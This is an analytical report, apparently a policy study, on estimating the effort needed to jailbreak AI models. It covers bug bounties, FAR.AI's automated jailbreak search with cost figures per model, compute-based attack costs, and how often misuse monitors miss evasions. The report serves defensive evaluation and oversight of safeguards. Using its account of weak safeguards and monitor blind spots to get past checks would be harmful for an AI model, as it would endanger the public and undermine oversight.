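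The Arena still provides useful evidence about crowds of red-teamers. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* counts 19 challenges and 8.5 million red-teaming conversations. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that in the first competition, in September 2024, clever participants could usually jailbreak even the best-guarded models within about a day. Models have become much more robust since then, and attacking agents takes more technical skill than fooling a chatbot, so fewer people are both able and willing to do it. The community still has about 15,000 members, but Fredrikson said it would be shrinking if the company had not worked to keep people engaged.

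### Reading a test with no finds

Bounties often end like Anthropic's first one, with many hours and no universal jailbreak. Such a right-censored result still puts a limit on how easy jailbreaks can be to find. If participants find them at a constant rate of λ per hour, the probability of finding none in H hours is

P(no finds) = e^(−λH)

If the true rate were ln(20)/H, or about 3/H, the test would have a 5 percent chance of finding nothing. At any higher rate that chance would be smaller, so 3/H is the 95 percent upper bound. The true rate may be far lower, or zero.

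A thousand hours of testing without a find are therefore compatible with a rate of one find per 333 hours, or about eight working weeks for one person. But if the public spends 10,000 equally skilled hours a day on the model, the developer cannot rule out as many as 30 finds a day. To rule out more than one a day, it would have needed 30,000 hours without a find, and to rule out more than one a month, 900,000. Anthropic's public demonstration drew about 530 hours a day, so 10,000 is a high assumption, though a popular model has far more users than a one-week contest.

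The same rule helps to reconcile Anthropic's results. The first bounty found no universal jailbreak in 3,000 hours, which could not exclude a rate of one per 1,000 hours. The public demonstration then produced one in 3,700 hours. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports four from a test of the previous generation, which used the same general design. It gives only the number of queries for that test, but if the participants worked at the pace of those who attacked the production version, they spent about 6,100 hours, or 1,500 hours per universal jailbreak. At that rate, a 3,000-hour test would find none 14 percent of the time. The first bounty's result is therefore compatible with the later finds even if the classifiers did not get worse.

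No attack got the production version to answer all eight questions in 1,736 hours, but that result is still consistent with a success rate as high as one per 579 hours. Even at that rate, the safeguards would protect well against a novice working alone, though only weakly against a large group of people.

Four private red-teaming organisations found no jailbreak in GPT-6 Astra that met OpenAI's criteria. The system card's account of their work omits how long they tried, so it is impossible to calculate evasion effort from their result.

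### Where the assumptions fail

The rate is unlikely to be constant. In the public demonstration, all four successes came in the last two days of seven. If effort was spread evenly and the rate never changed, the chance of that was less than 1 percent. Participants may have needed time to learn the system, and they may also have worked harder after Anthropic announced cash prizes on the third day. Either way, results from the first five days alone would have made the system look safer than it was.

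Because participants learn as they work, many short efforts are also not equal to a few long ones. Participants averaged about 16 hours in the first bounty and about 11 in the demonstration. In the later test of the previous generation, the four people who found universal jailbreaks reported an average of 27 hours. The first bounty's 3,000 hours may have included a lot of time from people who left before they were likely to succeed. A developer should publish how the hours were distributed, or at least how many people passed 30 or 50 hours.

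The rate can also jump overnight if a new technique published elsewhere makes a well-tested system easy to break. Every change to the model or its classifiers makes the earlier hours less relevant, so a developer who patches daily can't simply keep adding hours to H for a year and claim that the bound keeps falling.

The assumption of equal skill is even weaker. In 569,000 queries, nobody in the bounty for the two-stage classifier found a jailbreak that got answers to all eight questions. Cunningham and colleagues note that experts outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks for it, with substantial effort and automated tools. With GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI itself found new jailbreaks that got the model to help develop software exploits, while the four outside organisations found none that qualified. According to the GPT-6 Astra system card, much of the internal work used privileged information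 about the model's reasoning and the safeguard policies, which makes jailbreaks easier to find.

For the average member of the public, the error probably goes the other way. Bounty participants are volunteers who think they are good at jailbreaking, and they have a grader to check their work. If one of their hours is worth 100 hours of an ordinary user's time, the 1,736 hours against the production version equal 173,600 public hours, and a public spending 10,000 hours a day would find a universal jailbreak at most about once every six days. But nobody has measured the factor of 100, and the six-day figure scales directly with it. A developer could measure it by giving the same weakened system to bounty participants and ordinary users and comparing how fast each group breaks it.

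The hours are only estimates. Cunningham and colleagues reconstructed the total for the production version from usage logs. They left out queries from participants whom the classifiers refused less than 5 percent of the time, because some people may have joined to use the model for other things. A bounty that gives away free access and counts every hour of use as time spent attacking will overstate how thoroughly the system was tested.

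### One finder can lower the cost for everyone

The uplift model averages over novices who each work alone, but people share jailbreaks. Once somebody posts a universal jailbreak, a novice who would have needed 1,000 hours to find one needs only minutes. The risk then depends on how soon the first person finds one.

Suppose that 100 people attack a model at the same time, each with a constant chance of success per hour. Ninety-nine of them would need 10,000 hours on average, and one would need 10. The group's average is 9,900 hours, but the first success comes after each person has worked about 9.1 hours. If the developer makes the model twice as hard for the ninety-nine, the group's average almost doubles, but the time to the first success rises only to 9.5 hours. Without the fastest person, the first success would have taken about 101 hours.

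A developer that reports an average evasion time could thus show great progress while the risk from shared jailbreaks hardly changed. This is also the best argument for open bounties, because a large crowd is much more likely than a small team of contractors to include the one person in a hundred. Invitation-only programmes lose part of this advantage. For the ChatGPT agent bounty, OpenAI invited people with experience in red teaming, security, or chemical and biological risk, a criterion that might have excluded the lawyer from Melbourne.

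The same logic works in the developer's favour if the fastest finder reports to it, since one report lets it patch the jailbreak for everyone. Someone other than the finder can also report a jailbreak. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* explains that in May 2025, when the company moved its bounty participants to a new invite-only programme for Claude Opus 4, it also began accepting reports from people who had seen universal jailbreaks for biological threats on social media or forums. This shortens the time between a public post and a patch, but doesn't help with jailbreaks that their finders keep private.

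### Do separate searchers find the same weaknesses?

A bounty protects against a private jailbreak only if a participant finds the same one, or one so similar that the same patch stops both. There is little public data on how often this happens for AI models. For ordinary software, two well-known estimates from 2017 give different rates.

In the RAND report *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart studied more than 200 exploits for software flaws that the makers did not know about. They estimated that after a year, outsiders had discovered and disclosed only about 5.7 percent of the flaws in a private stockpile of this kind. In *Taking Stock*, Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris analysed more than 4,300 reported vulnerabilities and concluded that at least two parties had independently discovered 15 to 20 percent of them within a year.

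The figures differ partly because the samples do. The RAND exploits came from people who had kept them secret, presumably because they expected them to last. Herr and colleagues used flaws that people had reported to software makers, and such flaws are more likely to be in places where many people look. A jailbreak held by a patient attacker is more like the RAND exploits. If either figure applied to jailbreaks at a constant rate, a bounty would have a 0.5 to 2 percent chance of finding a given private jailbreak within the one-month grace period.

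Jailbreaks may well overlap more than software flaws do, because many of them may exploit the same few weaknesses in a model or its classifiers, while a large program has many separate places where something can go wrong. AISI expected to find more jailbreaks like those OpenAI had fixed in GPT-5.6, which is consistent with this. Similar jailbreaks are easier for a second person to find, and they suggest that patching one may leave others like it working.

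A developer could measure the overlap directly and use it to estimate how many jailbreaks remain unfound, with a method biologists use to count animals. Suppose the contractors find 8 different jailbreaks, the bounty participants find 6, and 4 appear on both lists. The contractors have found two thirds of the participants' jailbreaks, which suggests that their 8 are about two thirds of all jailbreaks, for a total of 12. The two groups together have found 10, so about 2 remain. If only one jailbreak appears on both lists, the estimated total rises to 8 × 6/1 = 48, with 35 still unknown. The estimate will usually be too low, because both groups find the easy jailbreaks first and miss the same hard ones, but a bare count of finds gives no estimate of how many remain. The method requires the developer to keep paying for duplicate reports, or at least to record them.

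### Why a bounty goes quiet

Fewer reports may mean only that participants have lost interest, as the Chalmers students did. Research on software bounties makes this plausible. Thomas Maillart, Mingyi Zhao, Jens Grossklags and John Chuang studied 35 public programmes in *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (2017). They found that a programme gains from attracting many researchers, but each researcher's chance of finding another bug falls faster than higher rewards can make up for. Researchers therefore have good reason to move to newly launched programmes, where the easy bugs haven't been found yet.

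If jailbreak hunters behave the same way, a standing bounty on one model will draw few reports after some months, however strong or weak the model's safeguards are. Moving the bounty to each new model, as OpenAI does, should bring people back, but attention will then be highest at launch and lowest later, when the model may have its most users. A developer should therefore track the number of jailbreaks found per hour of effort. If the jailbreaks found and the hours spent both fall by half, the model is as easy to break as before.

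### What a prize shows

An unclaimed prize is some evidence that finding a jailbreak costs more than the prize. The strength of that evidence depends on what the work pays. Participants in the public demonstration earned about $15 an hour on average, based on the $55,000 and all 3,700 hours. The production version had a single find in 1,736 hours, so even the maximum prize of $35,000 would have paid about $20 an hour. The best-paid of AISI's ordinary staff earn about $94 an hour. To match that at the same rate of finds, the prize would have to be about $163,000.

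Developers already pay such sums for other kinds of flaw. OpenAI's ordinary security bounty now offers up to $172,000 for exceptional critical findings (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*), more than three times the prize for a universal biology jailbreak. The comparison is rough because the security figure is a ceiling for rare cases and the jailbreak prize is a set reward, but an expert who can do both kinds of work has a financial reason to look for security flaws instead.

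Averages matter less to someone who expects to be much faster than others. If they expect to succeed in 30 hours, a $35,000 prize is worth more than $1,000 an hour to them. Low prizes therefore attract people who are confident or curious, or for whom the money goes further, and deter careful experts who expect a long search. The developer could learn more by raising the prize in steps until somebody claims it. That prize would be a rough upper limit on the cost of finding a jailbreak, and if people keep claiming prizes after the developer lowers the amount, the true cost is lower still.

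OpenAI's prize increase from $25,000 to $50,000 is hard to interpret this way. OpenAI may have raised the prize because nobody had claimed it, because too few people applied, or because jailbreaks of more capable models are more dangerous. An outsider would need to know the number of participants and claims to distinguish between these explanations.

A prize also has to be worth more to the finder than other uses of the jailbreak. Both $35,000 and $50,000 exceed the $30,000 that the novice in the 2025 proposal could spend, so a finder with only one such buyer would earn more by reporting. But a finder can sell the same jailbreak several times, and six sales at $10,000 each on an illicit market would bring in more than OpenAI's reward.

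Honest finders can also have reasons to wait. The doubled reward applied to GPT-5.5 too, so a participant with a working jailbreak in June could have earned twice as much by holding it until the July announcement, provided nobody else reported one first. A developer that raises prizes could remove this incentive by paying earlier finders the difference. Paying only the first finder encourages quick reporting but, as with contractors, leaves participants little reason to continue once somebody has won. The GPT-5.5 terms in OpenAI's programme description reserved the $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak and allowed smaller, discretionary awards for partial successes.

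Companies can justify confidentiality agreements for the jailbreaks themselves, but they have a much weaker case for keeping the statistics secret. The number of participants, the hours they spent and the number of separate jailbreaks they found would help an attacker very little, and without these figures nobody outside the company can calculate even the 3/H bound.

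## Automated estimates of what an attack costs

An automated test can supply some of the figures that companies leave out of their bounty results. A program that sends prepared attacks to a model logs every attempt and its price, and boredom and practice don't affect its results as they can a human tester's. An outsider with an ordinary paid account can run the same attacks on each new version of a model to produce a series of comparable numbers.

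### FAR.AI's test

FAR.AI's *AI Security Leaderboard* uses 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half are technical questions with little or no innocent use, and outside experts reviewed these questions. The other half state their harmful purpose more openly.

FAR.AI built its attacks from 67 building blocks, mostly adapted from public sources. These can be combined in more than 100 million valid ways, and each combination is a candidate universal jailbreak. FAR.AI drew 1,000 combinations at random, and one experienced red-teamer assembled another 500.

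Trying all 1,500 candidates on every request and four models would have taken more than two million attempts, so FAR.AI tested them in three stages. In the first, it tried each candidate on eight requests per domain and kept those that succeeded on at least half. The second stage used the same threshold on 24 new requests. In the third, FAR.AI tried the remaining candidates on all 72 requests in the domain and counted those that succeeded on at least 75 percent as universal.

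| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random candidates | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert candidates | Average cost per find, random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | more than $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | more than $14,200 |

The table counts a jailbreak if it is universal in at least one domain. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 in biology, so its announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, overstates the result when it describes the $58 as enough for an attack that worked in every domain.

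It found none in biology for Gemini 3.1 Pro either. When FAR.AI sent biological requests to these two models without a jailbreak, filters blocked at least four fifths of them before the model could answer. The same filters blocked none of the cyber requests. The two companies had apparently given biology a layer of protection that cyber lacked. Grok 4.5 also answered 15 of the 180 technical questions without a jailbreak when FAR.AI asked up to ten times.

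All these results date from late June and July 2026. FAR.AI promised to update the leaderboard as new models appeared, but its announcement still gives the July figures. Developers have since released GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2, Gemini 4 Neon and Grok 4.7.

### From finds to dollars

The $58 is an average, calculated by dividing what FAR.AI spent on random search against Grok 4.5 by the 63 finds. The whole search therefore cost about $3,700, which would buy 39 hours of work at the top of AISI's ordinary pay scale, and a developer could afford to repeat it for every release.

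FAR.AI considers the simple average too crude, because an attacker needs only one jailbreak and many of the finds may be variants of each other. Its second estimate imagines an attacker who tries candidates one at a time and stops at the first that proves universal. The expected cost is

cost = c × m × n × d

- c is the average price of one attempt.
- m is the average number of attempts per candidate.
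- n is the number of candidates the attacker expects to try before one succeeds.
- d is a correction for near-duplicates. It equals 1 if the successful candidates have no distinctive building blocks in common, and rises as they become more alike.

The attacker screens each candidate with 8 attempts and drops it if fewer than half succeed. A candidate that survives gets 103 attempts in total, enough to distinguish a true success rate of 85 percent from one of 75 percent with reasonable confidence. If a share s of the candidates survives the screen, then

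m = 8 + 95s

In an invented example, an attempt costs 5 cents, 10 percent of candidates survive the screen, one candidate in 50 succeeds and d is 1.5. The attacker averages 17.5 attempts per candidate, so the expected cost is 0.05 × 17.5 × 50 × 1.5, or about $66. Without the screen, the attacker makes 103 attempts on every candidate, and the expected cost is about $386.

FAR.AI's results for Grok 4.5 in the cyber domain differ even more. The simple average is $24, while the formula gives $206 for an attacker who screens first and $954 for one who doesn't. The model, the safeguards and the candidates are the same in all three cases, so a published price means little without a description of the attacker.

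FAR.AI varied the settings of its formula and found that Grok 4.5 was always the cheapest model to jailbreak, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro. The ranking is therefore reliable, but developers also need the size of the cost difference to estimate risk, and that depends on the settings. In the cyber domain, Gemini 3.1 Pro costs 2.8 times as much to jailbreak as Grok 4.5 for an attacker who screens and 6.5 times as much for one who doesn't.

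Much of the estimated cost comes from confirming statistically that a jailbreak is universal. A researcher may need 103 attempts to do this, but an attacker can start using the jailbreak without them. In FAR.AI's own sensitivity tests, requiring a higher success rate from a universal jailbreak oddly lowers the estimated cost, partly because confirming a higher rate takes fewer attempts.

The correction for near-duplicates is also doubtful. FAR.AI argues that one cluster of similar jailbreaks is harder to find than the same number of scattered ones. But if 20 candidates in 1,000 work, an attacker who tries candidates at random needs about 50 tries on average to find one that works, whether or not the 20 are similar. The correction makes more sense once the developer starts patching, because one patch may stop a whole cluster.

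The formula leaves out the cost of replacing banned accounts, although a search like this can involve hundreds of openly harmful requests. It also assumes that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software. FAR.AI says that its figures are useful for comparing models but are not market prices.

### The $14,200 bound

FAR.AI found no successful candidates for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so it had nothing to average and instead applied the 3/H bound, counting candidates rather than hours. After 1,000 failures, the bound implies that an attacker would have to try at least 333 random candidates on average.

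FAR.AI's calculation shows with 95 percent confidence that the average cost of a successful attack is at least $14,200. FAR.AI concludes that an attacker would have to spend at least that much, which is too strong because a lucky attacker can pay much less. If the average were exactly $14,200, one attacker in ten would succeed within the first $1,500.

The $14,200 bound is also puzzling because FAR.AI gives it for both kinds of attacker and for every model and domain without a find, although the price of an attempt differs between models. In the formula, an attacker whose screen rejects nearly everything makes about 8 attempts per candidate instead of 103. If $14,200 is right for the attacker who never screens, the bound for the one who does should be closer to $1,100. It is safer to read $14,200 as a rough common ceiling on what this test can detect.

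Either bound applies only to the attacks in FAR.AI's collection. The test leaves out attacks that adapt to a model's replies. Adam Gleave of FAR.AI says in The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* that the test is deliberately not the hardest possible. AISI has shown that automated search can defeat strong safeguards.

In expert tests of the same company's models, FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak in GPT-5.5, but AISI found one in an earlier version of that system in six hours. That time cost at most $564 per tester on AISI's ordinary pay scale. An outsider without AISI's access would probably pay more, but $14,200 is not a reliable minimum for what a skilled attacker would have to spend.

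### What the grader misses

FAR.AI used an AI model to grade several hundred thousand replies, too many for a person to read. The model checked whether each reply complied, was relevant and contained the harmful details FAR.AI expected. To check the grader, members of FAR.AI's red team labelled 600 replies by hand. The grader had wrongly counted 2.3 percent of the failures as successes and missed 23.6 percent of the real successes.

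When the grader misses a quarter of the successes, the effect is much larger if a jailbreak has to score 75 percent to pass. A jailbreak that worked on every request would score only about 76 percent on average, so a jailbreak would need a true success rate of about 98 percent to average 75 percent. In cyber, where the grader missed 11.4 percent of successes, a true rate of about 85 percent would be enough. In biology, the grader missed a third of successes. If those misses were random, a jailbreak that always worked would score 67 percent on average and would pass the final stage less than one time in ten.

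FAR.AI's clean result in biology might then partly reflect a strict grader. But the misses can't be entirely random, because ten expert candidates passed the bar in biology on the older Grok 4.3. The grader probably misses borderline replies more often than detailed ones, which would make the effect smaller for the best jailbreaks. The hand-labelled samples from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 contained no real successes, so the miss rate for the best-guarded models is unknown.

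FAR.AI says the misses do not change its comparison between models, and they can't explain a gap as large as 63 finds to none. But if the grader rejected working jailbreaks, the dollar figures are too high. FAR.AI also didn't check whether the answers were accurate, which could make the figures too low.

### What an expert adds

Random search represents an attacker who has software but no judgement. Comparing it with the 500 expert candidates shows how much judgement helps. On Grok 4.5, 77 percent of the expert candidates were universal in some domain, compared with 6.3 percent of the random ones, so an attacker with the expert's list would expect to try one or two candidates instead of 16. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the expected number falls from 56 to about 2.

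One expert wrote all 500 candidates, so another might have done much better or worse. The expert also had to divide the list equally among the basic types of attack and did not tailor the candidates to any model, which suggests that a determined specialist could improve on these results.

The expert mostly succeeded where random search did. Across the ten pairings of a domain with either Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, the two methods ranked the weak spots almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.93. Random search therefore seems useful to developers for finding which domains need work, even though it greatly overstates how long an experienced attacker would take to exploit them.

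That agreement may not hold for strong safeguards. Neither method found a universal attack on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so the test cannot show what an expert would add on those models.

### The same test on successive versions

FAR.AI ran its attacks on both Grok 4.3 and its successor, Grok 4.5. In biology, the number of universal jailbreaks among the expert candidates fell from ten to zero. In each of the other four domains, the number stayed about the same or rose, and random search found more universal jailbreaks overall on Grok 4.5. If a developer had reported only the total or only the biology result, readers could not have seen both the real improvement in biology and the lack of progress elsewhere.

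The results for successive Anthropic and OpenAI models are less informative. The test found no universal jailbreak for Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 or their successors, so its attacks were too weak to show whether the safeguards had improved. An automated test stays useful only if its attacks sometimes succeed.

Safeguards can also change while a model keeps its name. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, regularly sends models a set of 542 biology prompts called BioTIER. *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 46 percent of the hazardous prompts in its first test and 74 percent later, mostly because a new or stricter filter was blocking them. Grok 4.7's refusal rate fell from 88.5 percent in early October to about 80 percent a month later. BioTIER uses direct requests without jailbreaks, so it doesn't measure evasion effort, but a sudden change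 in refusals is an easy way to notice that an old estimate of that effort may be out of date.

Testing before release can catch a weakness in one safeguard that other safeguards hide. OpenAI gave SecureBio several variants of GPT-6.2 Astra, some with the outer classifiers switched off. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found that an early variant without those classifiers rarely refused requests for help with evading screening, unlike the equivalent variant of GPT-6 Astra. With the classifiers on, the model refused every time, so an attack test on the complete system could have missed that one safeguard had almost stopped working. SecureBio reported the problem, and OpenAI supplied a corrected variant before launch.

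Other automated trackers cover newer models than FAR.AI's, but none estimates what an attack costs. Gray Swan runs chemical and biological jailbreak tests on 54 models and reports the chance that a single attempt succeeds, which in biology was 2.9 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra and 6.2 percent for Gemini 4 Neon. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index that combines four public tests with its own test of whether refusals hold under common attacks. Neither tracker measures how hard it is to find a jailbreak that works repeatedly.

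FAR.AI also tested the models only through their APIs. A company may guard its consumer app differently, and GovAI recommends that developers report separately on how adequate their safeguards are for each major way they offer a model.

### Counting computation

The dollar cost of an attack changes when a company changes its prices, even if its safeguards stay the same. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by counting floating-point operations, the elementary calculations a computer performs when it runs a model. A model with N parameters needs about 2NL operations to process L tokens of text. The computational effort of an attack is the total number of operations for the target model and any other model the attacker uses.

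They plot the share of harmful requests on which an attack has succeeded against the average computation per request. Their main summary figure is the computation at which the attack has succeeded on half of the requests. If the attack doesn't reach half within ten queries, they record the figure as infinite.

The experiments covered ten small models with published weights and three automated attacks that require very different amounts of computation. For one family, Tulu 3, Ehghaghi and colleagues could test the same model after each stage of its training. The attack requiring the least computation reached the halfway point against the raw model after 9.2 trillion operations. The first stage of further training raised this to 52.4 trillion, but the next two lowered it to 40.9 and then 25.7 trillion. The model was also hardest to break after the first stage when tested with the other two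 attacks. A developer that measures evasion effort early in training and then continues to train may therefore release a model that is easier to break than the one it tested.

Safety training had mixed effects on another model, Qwen3-4B. It raised the cost of the two cheaper attacks by about 16 and 43 percent, but the most expensive attack, which requires access to the weights, reached the halfway point on the safety-trained version and not on the ordinary one. Within a single model, the cost also varied up to about fivefold between categories of harm, so, as with Grok, some categories are cheaper to attack than the average suggests.

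Measuring effort in computation can also make larger models seem more resistant than they are. The attack that used the most computation needed 20 times as many operations on a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters as on one with half a billion. But the larger model has 14 times as many parameters, so each query takes about 14 times as many operations even if the model is no harder to fool. Resistance accounts for a factor of only about 1.4. An attacker who uses a hosted model pays the company's price for each query, regardless of the computation required. Outsiders usually can't calculate that computation because companies keep the size of their models secret.

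The method therefore suits a developer comparing versions of its own model better than it suits an outside tester. FAR.AI estimates the one-off cost of finding a reusable jailbreak, which sets the starting point of the evasion cost curve, while Ehghaghi and colleagues estimate the cost per request, which is closer to its slope. Neither test includes bans or daily patches.

### When an expert hour buys more attempts

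Davies reported AISI's results in hours, while FAR.AI reports dollars. The two measures rise and fall together as long as people write attacks by hand. Once AI models do more of the searching for attacks, an hour of an expert's time produces many more attempts, and the two measures can diverge.

In this invented example, automation lets an expert make 50 times as many attempts per hour, while the developer makes its safeguards 10 times as hard to get past. Each attempt costs 9 cents, and an hour of the expert's time costs $94.

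| | Before automation | After automation |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts needed | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Attempts per expert hour | 100 | 5,000 |
| Expert hours | 100 | 20 |
| Cost of attempts | $900 | $9,000 |
| Cost of expert time | $9,400 | $1,880 |
| Total cost | $10,300 | $10,880 |

The safeguards are ten times stronger when measured in attempts, but they look five times weaker when measured in expert hours, and the total cost of an attack has hardly changed. All three results are correct, so a developer that published only one could choose whichever supported the conclusion it wanted.

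The uplift model takes the attacker's time as an input. If novices can get the same tools as experts, the fall from 100 hours to 20 is a real increase in risk, and the developer should use the 20-hour figure even though its safeguards have improved. If only experts have the tools, that figure overstates the risk. The developer would have to find out which tools novices use, and the answer could change within months.

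Automation also makes evasion easier to fit around other work, since a program can search overnight. Money then limits the attacker more than time does. The uplift model has no variable for money. The novice in the 2025 proposal has up to $30,000 and could pay for the whole $10,880 search.

A developer can separate the effect of better safeguards from that of better attacks by keeping two series of cost estimates. The first uses the same attacks on every version of the model, which shows how the safeguards have changed. The second uses the best attacks available at the time of each test, which is closer to the risk at that time. If the cost of the old attacks triples while the cost of the best ones stays level, attackers have kept pace with the safeguards.

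The unchanged set of attacks will gradually make models look safer than they are, because developers learn to stop those attacks. FAR.AI gave the companies its full findings so that they could fix the weaknesses, and it notes that jailbreaks copied word for word from public sources tend to work less well because companies patch them. A tester could slow this by keeping some attacks secret, but that would leave the companies exposed to weaknesses the tester knows about.

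## What live deployments show about real attackers

Red teams and automated tests only imitate attackers. A developer that hosts its model can also watch what real users try to do with it, which is the most direct way to check whether the red team's effort resembles an attacker's.

### What a developer can see

Classifier flags, human reviews and account bans leave a record of attempted misuse. A single flag often comes from an innocent question, but someone who rewords the same refused request thirty times is probably trying to get past the safeguards.

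Developers get some leads from outside sources. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page lists intelligence partners and public sources alongside the company's own detection tools and enforcement team. A tip from All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates the Russian mercenary group, led the company to a propaganda operation in the Central African Republic, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). When jailbreaks circulate online, a developer can also try them on its own model and search its logs for earlier use.

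The number of flagged requests or banned accounts doesn't show how many attackers there are, because one person can open ten accounts and several people can share one. DW reports that two researchers saw extremists splitting the cost of ChatGPT subscriptions. Someone who uses stolen credentials appears in the log under the legitimate customer's name.

These counts may rise because there are more attacks or because detection has improved. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. The share they rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33 percent in the first half of that period to 56 percent in the second. They think attackers are getting more dangerous help from AI, but concede that better detection may have contributed.

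Better detection alone could explain the rise only if Anthropic had become about two and a half times better at catching the riskier accounts, relative to the others. That would be a surprisingly large improvement in six months, so at least part of the rise is probably real. But Guru and colleagues included only accounts whose activity Anthropic knew in enough detail to classify, and that selection may also have changed over the year. Their risk score measures how concerning a case is, not how likely it is to end in harm, so a developer cannot use it as a success rate in the uplift model.

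### Estimating what the monitor misses

An evasion that gets past both the blocking classifier and the monitor leaves no flag. This is most likely when the same classifier both blocks and flags requests. Suppose the blocking classifier misses 10 percent of harmful requests and a separate monitor misses 20 percent. If their errors are independent, 2 percent of harmful requests get past both. If the monitor misses everything the classifier misses, the figure is 10 percent.

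A red team can help estimate this gap, because the developer knows when its own testers succeeded and can check how often the monitor noticed. The estimate is

total evasions = confirmed evasions by real users / share of red-team evasions flagged

Suppose the testers get past the safeguards 100 times from ordinary-looking accounts, and the monitor flags 80 of these. If reviewers confirm 120 flagged evasions by real users over the same period, the estimated total is 120/0.8 = 150, so the monitor missed about 30. Sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 20 to 50 missed evasions.

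The larger problem is that attackers may not work like the testers. Suppose half of the testers' 100 evasions reused known jailbreaks, and the monitor flagged all 50. The other half used questions that looked legitimate, and it flagged only 30. If real attackers use such questions nine times out of ten, the true detection rate is 64 percent, and the monitor missed about 68 evasions instead of the estimated 30. The estimate also leaves out techniques that none of the testers thought of.

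Testers who have no reason to fear a ban are probably less careful to avoid detection than attackers, which makes the monitor look better than it is. But expert testers may succeed in fewer attempts than a novice attacker and so trigger fewer flags, which has the opposite effect. The developer could reduce the first bias by paying testers extra for evasions that nobody notices.

It could also have outsiders test the live service without warning its staff. *AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026) describes such a test by the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok all refused the investigators' initial requests for help with violence and attacks on infrastructure. In under 12 hours per platform, they still got information from each that the office judged viable for planning an attack. This is much easier than finding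 a universal jailbreak, so the time is not comparable with AISI's. But a covert tester who also records every warning and ban can measure evasion effort and the detection rate in one exercise.

### Who the attackers were

Anthropic's September 2026 report covers misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It presents the most notable and novel cases, so it cannot show what typical misuse looks like. The table lists five of these cases. An API key is a code that lets software use a customer's account.

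| Actor | Persistence | Evidence about evasion |
|---|---|---|
| A lone French-speaking hacktivist | A month-long campaign that tracked 42 organisations and got inside at least 14 | Used only stolen API keys and switched between them |
| Suspected affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters | Repeated thefts, some within hours of first access | Used one victim's API key for about three weeks |
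| A Russian-speaking criminal actor | Attacks on about thirty AI companies in about four days | Tried more than a dozen routes to an unreleased Claude model, and all failed |
| Chinese-speaking operators, including two undergraduates | Roughly fifty targets, with AI agents working while their owners were away | Little sign of how long it took to get the model's cooperation |
| A Russian-speaking media operator in the Central African Republic | Daily propaganda for a radio station | Reframed a request after the model refused it |

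These cases show how persistent some attackers are, but not how many hours they spent trying to get past safeguards. The hacktivist's month is an observation of T, the total time an actor invests in an attempt, but it is right-censored because the campaign might have continued if Anthropic had not intervened. Long campaigns give investigators more chances to notice them, so a sample of detected campaigns probably contains too few short ones. A developer using these durations to estimate how much time attackers are willing to invest would have to correct for both the censoring, which biases the estimate downward, and the shortage of short campaigns, which biases it upward.

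Some operations may have had almost nothing to evade. A French advertising agency used Claude to write and rewrite at least 8,913 articles for about 70 fake news sites. Rewriting a news story is an ordinary request, and the harm came from how the agency used the results. *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports a biological case that also took an ordinary form. Someone asked Claude for help with a grant application, but the proposed research aimed to make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and escape immunity. Anthropic's systems blocked the request. A count of such blocks does not show whether the people making the requests meant harm or took them to another model.

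Anthropic found only one case of misuse of its best-guarded models, Claude Fable and Mythos, which involved illicit copying of a model's abilities. The safeguards may have kept attackers away, or attackers may have preferred models that were easier to use. Fable had also been public for less than three months of the period, and Anthropic may have missed some misuse. The finding is therefore only weak evidence that strong safeguards deter people.

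**Britain's account of AI-assisted attacks.** In November 2026, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) announced "a marked rise" since September in cyberattacks that use AI (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The agency's post, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, concerns frameworks originally designed for red teams that let AI agents carry out attacks. According to the FBI, both criminals and state-sponsored groups use the framework that currently gets the most attention.

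The agents search exhaustively and without fatigue, so victims can infer little from an attack's persistence about the patience of the person who started it. The NCSC linked the rise to these frameworks combined with cheap open models or illegal resellers of access. An attacker with an open model may spend no time on a hosted model's safeguards, and we cannot tell from the number of incidents which attackers spent time on them.

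Authorities' figures can also arrive late. Three weeks before the NCSC's announcement, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that experts had not yet seen exploitation rise to match the surge in newly discovered software flaws. The report and the announcement concern slightly different things, but at the start of November officials apparently did not clearly see a rise that the agency later dated to September. A developer with a one-month grace period cannot wait that long for confirmation.

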